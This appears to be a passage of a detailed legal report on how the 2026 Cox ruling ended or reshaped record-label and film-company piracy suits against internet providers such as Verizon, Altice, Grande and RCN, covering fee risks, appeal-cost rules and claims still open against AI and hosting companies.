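None of the dismissals set a precedent, because a precedent requires a court to rule on a point of law. The New York judge never decided the merits of Verizon's motion, and no judge applied *Cox* to Altice or to the film companies' claims against RCN. A provider facing a similar suit has to rely on *Cox* itself. The RCN dismissal also did not overturn Judge Castner's 2022 ruling that the film companies had a plausible vicarious claim. Copyright owners can still cite that ruling, although it does not bind other judges.

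### The risk of paying the provider's lawyers

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. But Section 505 of the Copyright Act lets a court "in its discretion" order the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees, as Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein explain.

Legal fees are far larger than ordinary court costs. When Cox won, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) awarded it $11,599.75 in costs, nearly all for printing. Cox says it spent more than $15 million defending and settling an earlier piracy suit, according to Law360's *Cox, Insurers Battle For Early Win In Media Coverage Suit*. Altice's fees were probably substantial too, since the *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)* in its case lists 14 defence lawyers from three firms, compared with four from one firm for Verizon.

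Courts generally treat a defendant as the winner when a case against it is dismissed with prejudice, so the dismissals alone would have given the providers grounds to ask the plaintiffs for fees. To remove that risk, the two sides agreed that each would pay its own costs, expenses and attorneys' fees. The providers gave up a possible fee award in exchange for a final end to the claims.

A written agreement also protects a plaintiff better than a favourable remark from the judge. In a case the Fifth Circuit (2026) reviewed, a Texas court dismissed a plaintiff's copyright claims with prejudice and ordered each party to bear its own fees, but the trial judge later awarded $500,000 in fees. The appeals court held that the judge could award fees but had not properly explained the amount, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit* (2026).

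Whether the providers would have won fees depends mainly on *Kirtsaeng v. Wiley* (2016). Supap Kirtsaeng bought cheap foreign editions of textbooks in Thailand and resold them in the United States. The publisher Wiley sued him and lost in the Supreme Court in 2013. Kirtsaeng then asked for more than $2 million in fees, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc*. The lower courts refused because Wiley's position had been reasonable.

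The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. It told judges to give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable, but to consider the other circumstances too. They must decide case by case, with no presumption for or against an award, as McDermott's *Kirtsaeng II* (2016) explains. An earlier decision, *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), had listed the main factors:

- whether the claim was frivolous,
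- what motivated the losing side,
- whether its factual and legal arguments were unreasonable, and
- whether an award was needed to compensate the winner or deter similar conduct.

On the first and third factors, the music companies had a good defence. When they sued Verizon, the Fourth Circuit had recently upheld Cox's contributory liability, and a Texas judge had allowed a similar claim against Altice to proceed. The head of the US Copyright Office has called *Cox* "a very sharp break from past precedent". Wiley had been in a similar position, because its reading of the law was reasonable until the Supreme Court rejected it.

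The providers could have relied on the fourth factor. In *Kirtsaeng*, the Court said that a judge may award fees to deter overaggressive copyright claims, even if the losing position was reasonable. Verizon and Altice could have pointed to a series of suits by the same companies, each with possible damages in the billions of dollars. That argument has some force, but it probably would not have outweighed the case law that supported the plaintiffs when they sued.

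The plaintiffs therefore faced a real but modest risk of having to pay for legal work done before March 2026. That risk would have grown if they had kept pursuing the same contributory claims after *Cox*, because they could no longer have argued that their position was reasonable.

### Why the plaintiffs gave up

The parties gave no reason in the stipulations, so any account of their motives is partly inference. The obvious explanation is that *Cox* had removed the legal basis for the contributory claims. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues* (2026) gave this explanation for the Verizon case, saying there "wasn't much of a case left", but only as a presumption.

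The best direct evidence of the labels' reasons comes from their other case, against Grande. In July 2026 their lawyer told the Fifth Circuit that they "do not intend to litigate the merits of this case further" under the new standard (Amstutz, 2026, *Appellees/Cross-Appellants’ Supplemental Letter Brief*). The labels had offered Grande the same terms that Verizon and Altice accepted, dismissal with prejudice and each side paying its own costs. Universal, Warner and Sony were behind both the Grande and Verizon suits, so their reasoning in April was probably similar.

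The letter is partisan evidence, because the labels were trying to avoid paying Grande's costs and had reason to present themselves as eager to stop. It also doesn't explain why the plaintiffs gave up their vicarious claims against Verizon, Altice and RCN, since the verdict against Grande was for contributory infringement.

*Cox* did not decide those claims. A plaintiff could drop only the affected part of a case, as the music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic did in April 2026 when they dismissed their contributory claims with prejudice and continued with the rest. But those publishers also accused Anthropic of infringing copyright directly. The music companies had no such claim against Verizon or Altice, so they would have had to continue on vicarious infringement alone.

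The wording of Rule 41(a) was at most a small obstacle to dropping individual claims. The rule refers to dismissing "an action", and the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2024) proposed an amendment to make dropping single claims easier. The judiciary's rules committee approved a final version in June 2026 for submission to the Judicial Conference, according to U.S. Courts' *Hon. Jesse Furman and Hon. Philip Halpern (21-CV-O)*. Under the existing rule, the music companies could have asked to amend their complaints to remove the claims.

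The vicarious claims were weak because they required proof that the providers profited directly from piracy, which the labels had failed to show against Cox. But even a 2% chance of winning $578 million, the value of the Verizon list at the Grande jury's rate, would be worth about $11.6 million before legal costs. The labels may have thought their chances were even lower, or worried about the effect of losing.

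If an appeals court had ruled that a flat monthly fee is not direct profit from piracy, the decision would have bound every federal trial court in its region. By dropping the cases, the plaintiffs kept the courts in New York, Texas and New Jersey from deciding the question against them. No plaintiff has given this as a reason for dropping its case, but avoiding such a ruling would make sense for companies that own large catalogues and expect to sue again.

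Fear of a fee award is a more plausible motive in the Altice and RCN cases than in the Verizon case. The labels could have withdrawn against Verizon by notice, which generally leaves no winner to claim fees, so they did not need to give up their claims permanently to avoid that risk. Still, providers do pursue fees when they can. Grande (2026) asked the Fifth Circuit for a judgment in its favour, its appeal costs and a chance to recover attorneys' fees in the trial court. It had turned down the labels' offer, and the labels attributed the refusal to its hope of recovering the cost of its appeal bond.

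The right to sue Verizon again may have been worth little. Because of the three-year time limit, a new suit in April 2026 would normally have covered only infringement since April 2023, and many of the notices were older than that. Under another part of *Rule 41*, a court can also order a plaintiff who drops a case and refiles it to pay the costs of the first one.

The labels may also have dropped the Verizon case partly to avoid the cost of discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, because they would still have needed evidence that Verizon's tolerance of piracy attracted customers. But discovery was probably almost finished in the Altice case, which was close to trial, and the music companies dropped both cases on the same day. This suggests that discovery costs were not the main reason.

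The labels' own suit against RCN complicates all of these explanations. According to Van der Sar, it was still open in September 2026, when RCN asked the judge to dismiss it under *Cox*. If the labels always withdrew after losing the contributory theory, that case should have ended in April too. They may have wanted to preserve the vicarious claim, or the two sides may have disagreed about fees, but there is no public evidence of which.

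### Whether the parties settled

Broadband Breakfast wrote that the parties in the Verizon and Altice cases "had settled", although the filings cover only dismissal and costs. Moreno reported instead that the music companies told the court they were dropping the Verizon case.

The absence of the word "settlement" from a dismissal proves little about whether the parties settled. Warner settled with the AI music company Udio in November 2025, but the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025) does not mention the settlement. Parties have also agreed to almost the same dismissal terms in very different circumstances. Each side bore its own costs when Altice ended the BMG group's suit in 2024 and when the film companies dropped their suit against Grande in 2023. Yet Altice had set aside money for a settlement, while the general counsel of Grande's parent company, Astound, said it had paid nothing.

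The events before a dismissal are more informative. Universal agreed in April 2026 to end its copyright suit against the French music company Believe, also with prejudice. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026) reports that the two sides had paused that case months earlier to negotiate, so a settlement is a reasonable inference. Verizon and Altice had instead paused their cases to wait for the Supreme Court, and the parties in the Altice case did not mention settlement talks when they asked in April for more time to study the ruling.

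The providers also had much less reason to pay than Altice had in 2024, when the case law favoured the labels. After *Cox*, the main claim against them was almost certain to fail. A secret payment or a private promise to cooperate on piracy notices is possible but unlikely. "Settled" is accurate only in the sense that both sides agreed on how to end the case, and "dropped" makes it clearer that the plaintiffs gave way.

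## The record labels' cases against Grande and RCN

The record labels offered Grande the same terms that Verizon and Altice had accepted, and Grande refused. Unlike those two companies, Grande had been through a jury trial, which it lost. It says it then spent about $4 million on a bond that kept the labels from collecting the award while it appealed. The labels' case against Grande's sister company RCN also remained open after the April dismissals, although it had never been close to trial.

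### From the lawsuit to the verdict

In the early 2000s, Grande disconnected a subscriber after receiving an infringement notice and took "punitive measures" if the conduct continued, according to *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks* (Higginson, 2024). The private equity firm ABRY Partners bought Grande in 2009 and brought in another company to run it. In October 2010, the new managers stopped terminating subscribers for infringement, however many notices arrived. For nearly seven years, Grande only sent subscribers letters saying that infringement was unlawful and should stop.

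The labels had damaging evidence about those years. In one year, Grande received notices accusing more than forty subscribers of over 1,000 infringements each, and one subscriber of nearly 14,000. An employee warned colleagues that some customers were "up to their 54th notice" and that Grande had no process for dealing with them. Grande cut off every subscriber who stopped paying during the same period, but its representative admitted at trial that it would not have terminated a customer even after a thousand infringement notices.

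When BMG won its verdict against Cox in December 2015, Grande counted the notices it had received from Rightscorp, the monitoring firm behind BMG's case. It also discussed a letter from Rightscorp requesting a meeting, but it declined to meet and kept its policy. It resumed terminations only after the labels sued in April 2017. Grande disputed part of this history, saying that before 2010 it had only occasionally suspended customers. Its record was still worse than Cox's, because Cox had suspended many subscribers and terminated a few.

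Before trial, the judge ruled that Grande did not qualify for the DMCA safe harbor, and Grande did not contest this on appeal. He had also dismissed the labels' vicarious infringement claim at the start of the case, and the labels did not contest the dismissal. They were therefore relying entirely on contributory infringement when the Supreme Court narrowed that form of liability in 2026.

The three-week trial took place in Austin in October 2022. Ten jurors deliberated for a day and a half, found Grande liable for wilful contributory infringement and awarded the labels $46.8 million. The judge entered judgment in January 2023. The labels then asked for over $12 million more in legal fees and interest, as TorrentFreak's *Major Labels Want ISP to Pay Additional $12 Million* reported. In January 2025 the judge denied their motion for fees and costs because the litigation was continuing, but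 left them free to renew it.

### The appeal

Grande told the Fifth Circuit that the Supreme Court had recognised only two kinds of contributory infringement: supplying a product with no commercially significant lawful use, and taking clear steps to encourage infringement. Justice Thomas adopted almost exactly this test in *Cox*.

Higginson thought that Grande had made "several strong arguments" but ruled against it in October 2024. The Fifth Circuit had accepted material contribution as a basis for liability in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), and he found no Supreme Court decision that clearly overruled that case. He distinguished the Betamax case because Grande, unlike Sony, had a continuing relationship with its customers. Ochoa later made the same point against Thomas.

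Grande also objected that no copyright owner would bother to prove inducement if material contribution were enough. Higginson agreed that plaintiffs would usually prefer the easier claim, but he considered this a policy argument that could not override *Alcatel*. The court upheld liability but threw out the damages, because the trial judge had counted songs from the same album separately, and ordered a new trial on the amount.

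Grande asked the Supreme Court to review the liability ruling in March 2025. *Brief in Opposition* (Clement, Murphy and Wynosky, 2025) opposed the request, arguing that every appeals court to consider the question had accepted that a provider could be liable for its subscribers' infringement. The justices left the petition undecided until they had ruled on *Cox*. On April 6, 2026, they granted it, vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*.

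The Supreme Court often does this when it has just changed the law that a lower court applied. It heard no argument about Grande and did not decide whether Grande was liable. Its one-page judgment also awarded Grande $300 in costs.

The Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's 2024 judgment, in which the Fifth Circuit had thrown out the jury's award 18 months earlier. Some reports misdescribed the Supreme Court's order. TorrentFreak wrote that it vacated a "$46.7 million verdict", and Music Business Worldwide that it vacated "the 2022 judgment". Bloomberg Law covered the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Appeals Court Undoes $47 Million Music Piracy Award Against ISP* (2024) and described the sequence correctly in *High Court Sends Grande Case Back to Fifth Circuit After Cox* (2026).

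The Supreme Court's order cancelled the whole 2024 judgment, including the part that had thrown out the $46.8 million award. Formally, that put the trial court's January 2023 judgment back before the Fifth Circuit. The labels have not tried to revive the award, and *Cox* leaves them no realistic way to defend the finding of liability behind it. But the Fifth Circuit still has to dispose of the 2023 judgment, and the two sides disagree about how.

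### The bond

A party that wins money in federal court can normally start collecting it 30 days after the judgment. The loser can prevent collection during an appeal by providing a supersedeas bond, in which another company, the surety, guarantees payment if the appeal fails. The surety charges a premium.

Grande had to provide a bond for the full $46.8 million. It told the labels the premiums came to roughly $4 million, though Amstutz, the labels' lawyer, complained that Grande had never substantiated the figure. The labels proposed that each side pay its own costs, which would leave Grande to pay all of the premiums. Verizon and Altice had no bond premiums to pay, so the same offer was worth much more to them.

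The labels said that Grande turned them down because it hoped to recover the premiums. That is probably one reason, but Grande also wants the chance to recover its attorneys' fees. After nine years of litigation and a three-week trial, those fees may be larger than the premiums.

On July 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit granted Grande's request for both sides to submit short letters on the effect of *Cox*. They filed the letters on July 29.

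### Grande's request for a judgment in its favour

Grande Communications' *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision* (2026) asked the Fifth Circuit to decide the case itself instead of returning it to the trial court. Grande pointed out that the same three record groups had brought the same claim against Cox, and that Higginson had quoted the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in *Cox* when he ruled against Grande. The Supreme Court had since rejected that reasoning.

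The labels could now win only by proving that Grande had induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Grande gave three reasons why they could not argue inducement:

- **Judicial estoppel.** A party that has won by taking one position generally cannot switch to the opposite one later in the same case. The labels' lawyer had told the jury that they "don't need to prove inducement", and the Fifth Circuit had accepted that position.
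- **Forfeiture.** A party usually loses an argument that it did not make in the trial court. The labels had argued only material contribution there.
- **No evidence.** Grande had insisted at every stage that the labels needed to prove inducement, and they had never tried to show that they could.

The first two reasons are weaker than Grande suggested. Material contribution was enough under Fifth Circuit law when the labels made their case, and courts sometimes excuse a party for omitting an argument it did not need at the time. The lack of evidence is much harder to overcome. If the labels had found an advertisement or email that encouraged piracy, they would have had good reason to use it, because it would also have strengthened their case for wilfulness.

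Grande overstated its own conduct when it wrote that, like Cox, it had "repeatedly discouraged" infringement by warning subscribers, suspending service and terminating accounts. According to Higginson's opinion, Grande did not suspend or terminate any subscriber for infringement between October 2010 and May 2017, the period that mattered most. The overstatement is unlikely to change the result, because Grande was right that *Cox* does not require a provider to discourage piracy.

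On tailoring, Grande relied on the lawful uses of an internet connection, as Cox had, and added that the labels had never argued otherwise.

Most of this answered arguments the labels did not intend to make, since they had already decided not to contest liability any further. Grande wanted to show that a remand would be pointless. If the labels could not win under the new test, the Fifth Circuit could enter judgment for Grande without one, which would also improve Grande's chances of recovering costs.

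Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported on June 1 that the Fourth Circuit had similarly sent the labels' case against Cox back for the trial court to enter judgment in Cox's favour. That precedent gives Grande only limited help, because the Supreme Court itself had decided that Cox was not liable and had made no such finding about Grande.

### The labels' case for walking away

The labels asked the Fifth Circuit to vacate the trial court's judgment and send the case back. Amstutz wrote that this is the court's normal practice when the Supreme Court changes the law during an appeal, and cited four earlier cases. Each side would pay its own appeal costs, as the Fifth Circuit had ordered in 2024.

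The labels' promise not to litigate the merits weakens this request. Courts usually remand a case so that the trial court can apply the new law, perhaps after hearing more evidence. Here the trial judge would have nothing to decide about liability, and the main effect of a remand would be to leave Grande with the cost of the bond.

As a fallback, if the Fifth Circuit ruled for Grande on liability, the labels wanted it either to order each side to bear its own costs or to let the trial court decide who should bear them. They gave four reasons why Grande should not simply recover the $4 million.

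One reason was fairness, since Grande had failed to persuade the jury, the trial judge or the Fifth Circuit and owed the changed outcome to "the intervening success of another litigant". This reasoning understates Grande's part in the result, because Grande had urged the Fifth Circuit to adopt nearly the same test that the Supreme Court later chose, and had paid for the bond while it made that argument.

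The labels' complaint about delay is stronger. Grande could have asked the trial court to release the bond after the Fifth Circuit threw out the damages on October 9, 2024. It waited until July 2025 to ask the labels to agree and until August 29 to ask the court, which released the bond four days later. Grande had told the judge that the premiums were "significant" but had not explained why it waited.

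That complaint covers only part of the bill. If the premiums built up evenly from the January 2023 judgment, about a third of them, or roughly $1.4 million, fell in the disputed period. Grande would still have a claim to the other $2.6 million.

The labels also wanted to deduct $191,618 from anything they owed, for expert costs they had not yet collected from Grande. The trial judge had ordered Grande to reimburse the labels' legal fees and expert costs after it filed a "meritless" motion to exclude one of their experts' reports. Even if the labels won both this point and the argument about delay, they could still owe about $2.4 million.

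The labels' remaining argument could eliminate the whole bill. Federal statutes list the litigation costs that a court can make the losing side pay, and bond premiums are not on the list. In *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot go beyond that list without express statutory authority. The labels argued that a court rule allowing the recovery of bond premiums was therefore not enough.

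Grande can plausibly answer that the Supreme Court adopts the appellate rules under a power Congress gave it by statute, and submits them to Congress before they take effect. It is uncertain whether that amounts to the "express" authority *Rimini* requires, and the labels said the Fifth Circuit had never decided the question.

### How Appellate Rule 39 divides the costs

Rule 39 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure determines who pays for an appeal. It covers filing fees, printing and transcripts as well as bond premiums, but not the lawyers' fees. The text in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 39. Costs* (2025) makes the result depend largely on what the appeals court does with the judgment below:

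- If it reverses the judgment, the side that had won in the trial court pays.
- If it affirms the judgment or dismisses the appeal, the side that appealed pays.
- If it vacates the judgment, each side bears its own costs.

The parties can agree to a different arrangement, or the appeals court can order one. The Supreme Court (2025) changed the default for vacated judgments from December 1, 2025, and applied the new rule to pending appeals where that was "just and practicable". Before the change, neither side recovered costs when a judgment was vacated unless the court ordered it.

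The difference between reversing and vacating a judgment is less clear than the rule suggests. In an earlier case, a group of Texas cities led by San Antonio won a judgment against several online travel companies over hotel taxes. The companies posted bonds and appealed, and the Fifth Circuit "vacated and rendered" the judgment, cancelling it and deciding the case in the companies' favour. The court later treated this as a reversal, so San Antonio had to pay more than $2.2 million, most of it for bond premiums.

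San Antonio wanted the trial court to reduce the bill for fairness, but the Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow this. Alito (2021) explained in *City of San Antonio, Texas v. Hotels.com, L. P.* that only the appeals court can decide how to divide the costs, although it may delegate that decision to the trial court. Otherwise, the trial court checks that the amount is correct and that the winner "necessarily" incurred it.

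This is why the labels raised fairness with the Fifth Circuit now. If that court rules for Grande and says nothing about costs, the trial judge cannot excuse the labels from paying them on the ground that they lost because the law changed. The labels could still argue to the trial judge that the premiums after October 2024 were unnecessary. The San Antonio case does not settle their challenge to the rule itself, because the parties in that case disputed which court had discretion over the costs.

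| What the Fifth Circuit could do | Appeal costs under Rule 39 | Effect on the bond premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Enter judgment for Grande and leave the default rule in place | The labels pay | Grande can claim about $4 million, but the labels can contest the amount and the rule's validity |
| Enter judgment for Grande but order each side to bear its own costs | Each side pays its own | Grande bears them |
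| Vacate the trial court's judgment and send the case back, as the labels want | Each side pays its own by default | Grande bears them |
| Leave the division of costs to the trial court | The trial judge decides | Either side could bear them, or the two could share them |

Attorneys' fees would be a separate dispute in every case. Grande would have to ask the trial judge for them under Section 505 of the Copyright Act, and a judgment in its favour would help establish that it had won.

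The Fifth Circuit had not announced a decision by early September 2026, when Van der Sar wrote that the case was formally still open. No later ruling has been found.

### The labels' suit against RCN

The labels sued RCN in New Jersey in August 2019, two years after they sued Grande. They again relied on Rightscorp's notices and alleged that RCN had become a "haven for infringement", according to JD Supra. They also sued Patriot Media Consulting, a management firm that they said partly owned RCN and made its policy decisions.

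RCN and Patriot each asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. TorrentFreak's *Internet Provider RCN Fails to have Piracy Liability Lawsuit Dismissed* reported that RCN argued it could not stop its customers' infringement and gained no direct financial benefit from it. In 2020 Judge Shipp let both the contributory and the vicarious claims against RCN proceed but dismissed the claims against Patriot, according to Loeb & Loeb. The labels therefore still had a vicarious claim against RCN, but not against Grande, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox*.

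RCN's countersuit over the notices failed in April 2022, and the main case stalled a month later. The parties were arguing over whether RCN could withhold internal records about its handling of infringement notices as privileged. Magistrate Judge Bongiovanni postponed all depositions of fact witnesses until the parties had resolved the exchange of documents. More than four years later, after at least 20 letters to the court about discovery, the depositions still had not begun.

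In April 2026, while the labels were dropping their suits against Verizon and Altice, RCN notified the New Jersey court of the impact of *Cox*. The labels did not drop their case against RCN. In early September, RCN asked the court to reconsider the 2020 ruling and dismiss both claims with prejudice, calling the case "virtually identical" to *Cox*.

RCN also accused the labels of filing the case in 2019 to pressure Grande in settlement talks, and of keeping it alive in the hope that RCN would pay to avoid a ruling on the disputed records. Van der Sar reported these accusations before the labels had responded. They are RCN's inferences about the labels' motives, and the millions of notices gave the labels an obvious reason to sue anyway. But the privilege dispute could help explain why this case did not end in April with the others.

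Grande's case was still open after *Cox* because Grande had refused to accept the labels' terms. RCN was therefore not quite right when it said that copyright owners had dismissed every secondary infringement suit against a provider except the one against RCN.

The motion is strong on contributory infringement. A court can revisit an earlier ruling in an unfinished case when the law changes, and Shipp allowed the claim on a theory the Supreme Court has since rejected. To save the claim, the labels would need to identify something RCN did to encourage piracy.

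The vicarious claim is harder for RCN to defeat. RCN relied mainly on the Fourth Circuit's ruling about flat fees, which followed a full trial and does not bind a New Jersey court. RCN wants the court to reject the claim before the labels have questioned any witnesses about the facts, but Judge Castner let the film companies' similar claim proceed in 2022.

No decision on RCN's motion is known. If the court dismisses only the contributory claim, the labels will have to either pursue RCN for vicarious infringement alone or drop the suit, as they did with those against Verizon and Altice.

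## What copyright owners can still try

To hold an internet provider responsible for piracy, copyright owners must prove either that it profited directly from infringement it could have controlled or that it intended its customers to infringe. The labels proved neither against Cox. Since March 2026, such claims have fared better against companies that host files or supply software. Copyright owners can also pursue the pirates themselves or ask Congress to change the law.

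### Vicarious infringement and the flat fee

For vicarious liability, the Fourth Circuit requires that the financial benefit "flow directly" from the infringement, as Ballard Spahr (2026) summarised its test. A provider that charges everyone the same monthly fee meets that test only if piracy changes what customers buy.

Suppose a provider charges $60 a month and 500 of its customers pirate films. If 50 of them chose the provider because a rival had threatened to disconnect them, it earns $3,000 a month from tolerating piracy. If all 500 would have signed up anyway, it earns nothing extra from the piracy, however much they download.

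A copyright owner therefore needs evidence of why people joined, stayed or paid for a faster plan. A survey of subscribers or a provider's own research into why customers cancel might supply it. The film companies suing WOW! had little such evidence beyond an old Reddit comment.

The labels' case against RCN is likely the next test. According to Van der Sar, RCN argues that its subscribers pay the same price whether they pirate music or browse social media. The price is the same, but this argument leaves out customers who might have chosen another provider if RCN had been stricter.

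One judge has already confirmed that *Cox* did not change vicarious liability. In November 2025, the pay-TV company DISH Network won a $41.85 million default judgment against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company that rents out servers. DISH had accused it of ignoring more than 500 takedown notices while pirate television services streamed from those servers. Virtual Systems tried to use *Cox* to escape the judgment in April 2026 (Van der Sar, *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*). Judge Barbara Jacobs Rothstein refused that autumn, writing that *Cox* "did not review or alter vicarious liability". Vicarious liability was enough by itself to support the judgment.

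The decision gives little guidance on how to prove such a claim against an access provider. Virtual Systems had not appeared in court before it lost, so nobody tested DISH's evidence. It had also advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting, presumably to attract customers, and the labels lacked evidence of that kind against Cox.

In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed a vicarious infringement claim that authors had brought against the chipmaker Nvidia over pirated books, because they had not plausibly alleged that Nvidia had a legal right to control the infringers or a direct financial interest in the infringement. He gave them 21 days to try again, according to TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026).

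Websites that host other people's material face more risk than access providers. The law professor Justin Hughes said in Bloomberg Law's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) that infringing works can benefit such a site by drawing users and keeping their attention. A site that sells advertising may earn more with every visit, while an access provider collects the same fee however many films a customer downloads.

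### Inducement and tailored services

Copyright owners have won their clearest ruling under the new test for contributory infringement in the same case against Nvidia. Besides chips, Nvidia makes software that other companies use to build language models. The authors Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan say this software included scripts that automatically downloaded The Pile, a collection of training text, and prepared it for use. The Pile contained Books3, a set of books copied from the pirate site Bibliotik.

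Nvidia argued in an April 3 brief that *Cox* defeated the contributory claim "as a matter of law" (NVIDIA, 2026). It wanted the court to consider its software as a whole, which has many lawful uses. Judge Tigar instead considered only the scripts, and on May 5 he let the claim proceed because they allegedly had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*). He contrasted the scripts with Cox's internet service and with the video recorders in the Betamax case.

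The result depended on how narrowly the judge defined the service. A single feature may fail the test when a court considers it alone, even though almost any large product would pass as a whole. A copyright owner suing an access provider would struggle to use this approach, because the same connection carries lawful and unlawful traffic. The complaints against Verizon and Altice described no component that the providers had built for piracy.

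Nvidia may still win. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, stresses that Tigar had to assume the allegations were true. Books3 was also only one part of The Pile, so Nvidia could try to show that customers had lawful uses for the rest.

Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a ruling that is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company, says it sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and Twitter did nothing. On March 31, six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a California federal court let the case continue. The court said in a footnote that *Cox* was different because the internet provider had at least tried to discourage infringement.

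Thomas treated Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not induced infringement, but he did not make them a condition of avoiding liability. A company that ignores every notice has still not encouraged anyone to infringe. If ignoring notices were enough to make a provider liable, the labels would have had a good claim against Verizon, which they accused of doing that. They dropped the claim three weeks after the *Grecco* ruling.

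X stores the photograph and can delete it without affecting anything else, whereas Verizon can only disconnect the household. That is a good reason to expect more of X, but it does not obviously matter under Thomas's test. Lawyers disagree about whether courts will consider it. Hughes told Bloomberg Law that liability for wilful blindness would be difficult to fit into the ruling, while the copyright lawyer Jeffrey Wakolbinger would not rule out such liability for a provider that made no effort at all.

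A September ruling against Tesla raises a similar doubt. Elon Musk had reposted another X user's post containing James Quilici's drone video of a Tesla diner. Quilici, who has no lawyer, sued Tesla, and Judge Josephine Staton allowed his contributory claim to proceed. According to *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* (Rijo, 2026), the order establishes that a repost can amount to a "material contribution", a phrase from the test that the Supreme Court dropped. Reposting is at least an act, unlike leaving a customer connected. But the other user had posted the video six days earlier, so Musk can hardly have induced the original upload and at most encouraged the video's continued display.

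**AI companies** have used *Cox* more widely. Copyright owners have tried to hold developers of chatbots and image generators responsible for helping users produce infringing material. The music publishers suing Anthropic dropped that part of their case in April, the day before Anthropic was due to ask for judgment without a trial. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic still argued in its filing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to generate infringing text, and that its Claude model had substantial lawful uses.

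Under the tailoring test, a general-purpose chatbot is closer to an internet connection than to Nvidia's scripts, but inducement depends more on how the developer promoted the chatbot. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal rely on that distinction in their suit against the image generator Midjourney, which has asked a California court to narrow the case because of *Cox*. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios say that Midjourney misreads the decision and that they can still sue over intentional promotion of infringement.

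Other disputes are less advanced:

- A California judge had only just let authors expand their case against Meta with a contributory claim when the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, according to Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*. Within days, Meta was citing the decision in two other suits, as noted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications* (2026).
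- News publishers have sought to plead that Microsoft "tailored" its systems to infringement by OpenAI. No ruling on that theory has come to light. The publishers are also fighting over whether training on news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. If it is, there may be no infringement by OpenAI for Microsoft to have assisted.
- X has cited *Cox* against a group of music publishers. Yout, a service for saving audio from streaming sites, has looked for help from the decision in its dispute with the RIAA.

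These defendants differ from Verizon or RCN because they allegedly wrote a tool for copying pirated books, stored the infringing file, or built the system that produced it. An access provider might resemble them more if it offered more than a connection. Suzanne Hengl, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, expects copyright owners to test whether such providers can be held liable for inducement. A provider that bundled its broadband with a media player and advertised the player as a way to watch pirated films would be an easy case of inducement. None of the defendants in the seven suits did this.

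### Suing subscribers and pirate sites

*Cox* did not change the liability of people who infringe copyright themselves. A label can still sue a subscriber who shares its songs, and it does not need to prove intent, control or profit.

Suing individual subscribers is still difficult, for the same reasons that first led copyright owners to pursue the providers. The owner has to get the subscriber's name from the provider, usually with a court's permission. The owner then has to prove more than that this person paid for the connection, as *Cobbler Nevada* showed.

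Suits against individual subscribers also bring in far less money than suits against providers. Someone who shared ten songs would owe at least $7,500 in statutory damages, and the labels would need 6,240 such judgments to match the $46.8 million they won from Grande. A jury could award much more against a wilful infringer, but few households could pay it. The Copyright Office has a small-claims board that is cheaper than a federal court, but the accused person can opt out. Subscriber suits may still deter some people or produce modest settlements.

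Copyright owners can instead sue the operators of pirate sites. Thirteen publishers won a $19.5 million default judgment against WeLib, an unauthorised online library. The Manhattan judge also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. That order gave the publishers something close to site blocking under existing law. But a federal injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting in concert with them, and a provider that only carries traffic could argue that it is neither.

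DISH's case against Virtual Systems shows that an American court can put pressure on American businesses that deal with a foreign pirate but has much less power over the pirate itself. A Seattle data centre evicted Virtual Systems after DISH presented its court order, according to the company's lawyer. Yet DISH counted at least 176 further instances of its programmes streaming from Virtual Systems' servers over about three months.

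### Restoring liability through Congress

Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, is the most prominent official critic of *Cox*. At Stanford Law School on April 3, 2026, she called it "shocking" that the Court had discarded decades of law with so little analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026). *New Legislation May Be Necessary To Fix Flawed Cox Ruling* (Cicero, 2026) also quotes her describing the decision as "somewhat cataclysmic".

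Perlmutter was more measured before a Senate subcommittee on May 12. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the ruling had upset the balance of the DMCA, she said it had left "a bit of a hole in the law". *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that she told the senators Congress could write contributory infringement into the Copyright Act, or deal directly with infringement that occurs through online services, possibly by allowing no-fault injunctions.

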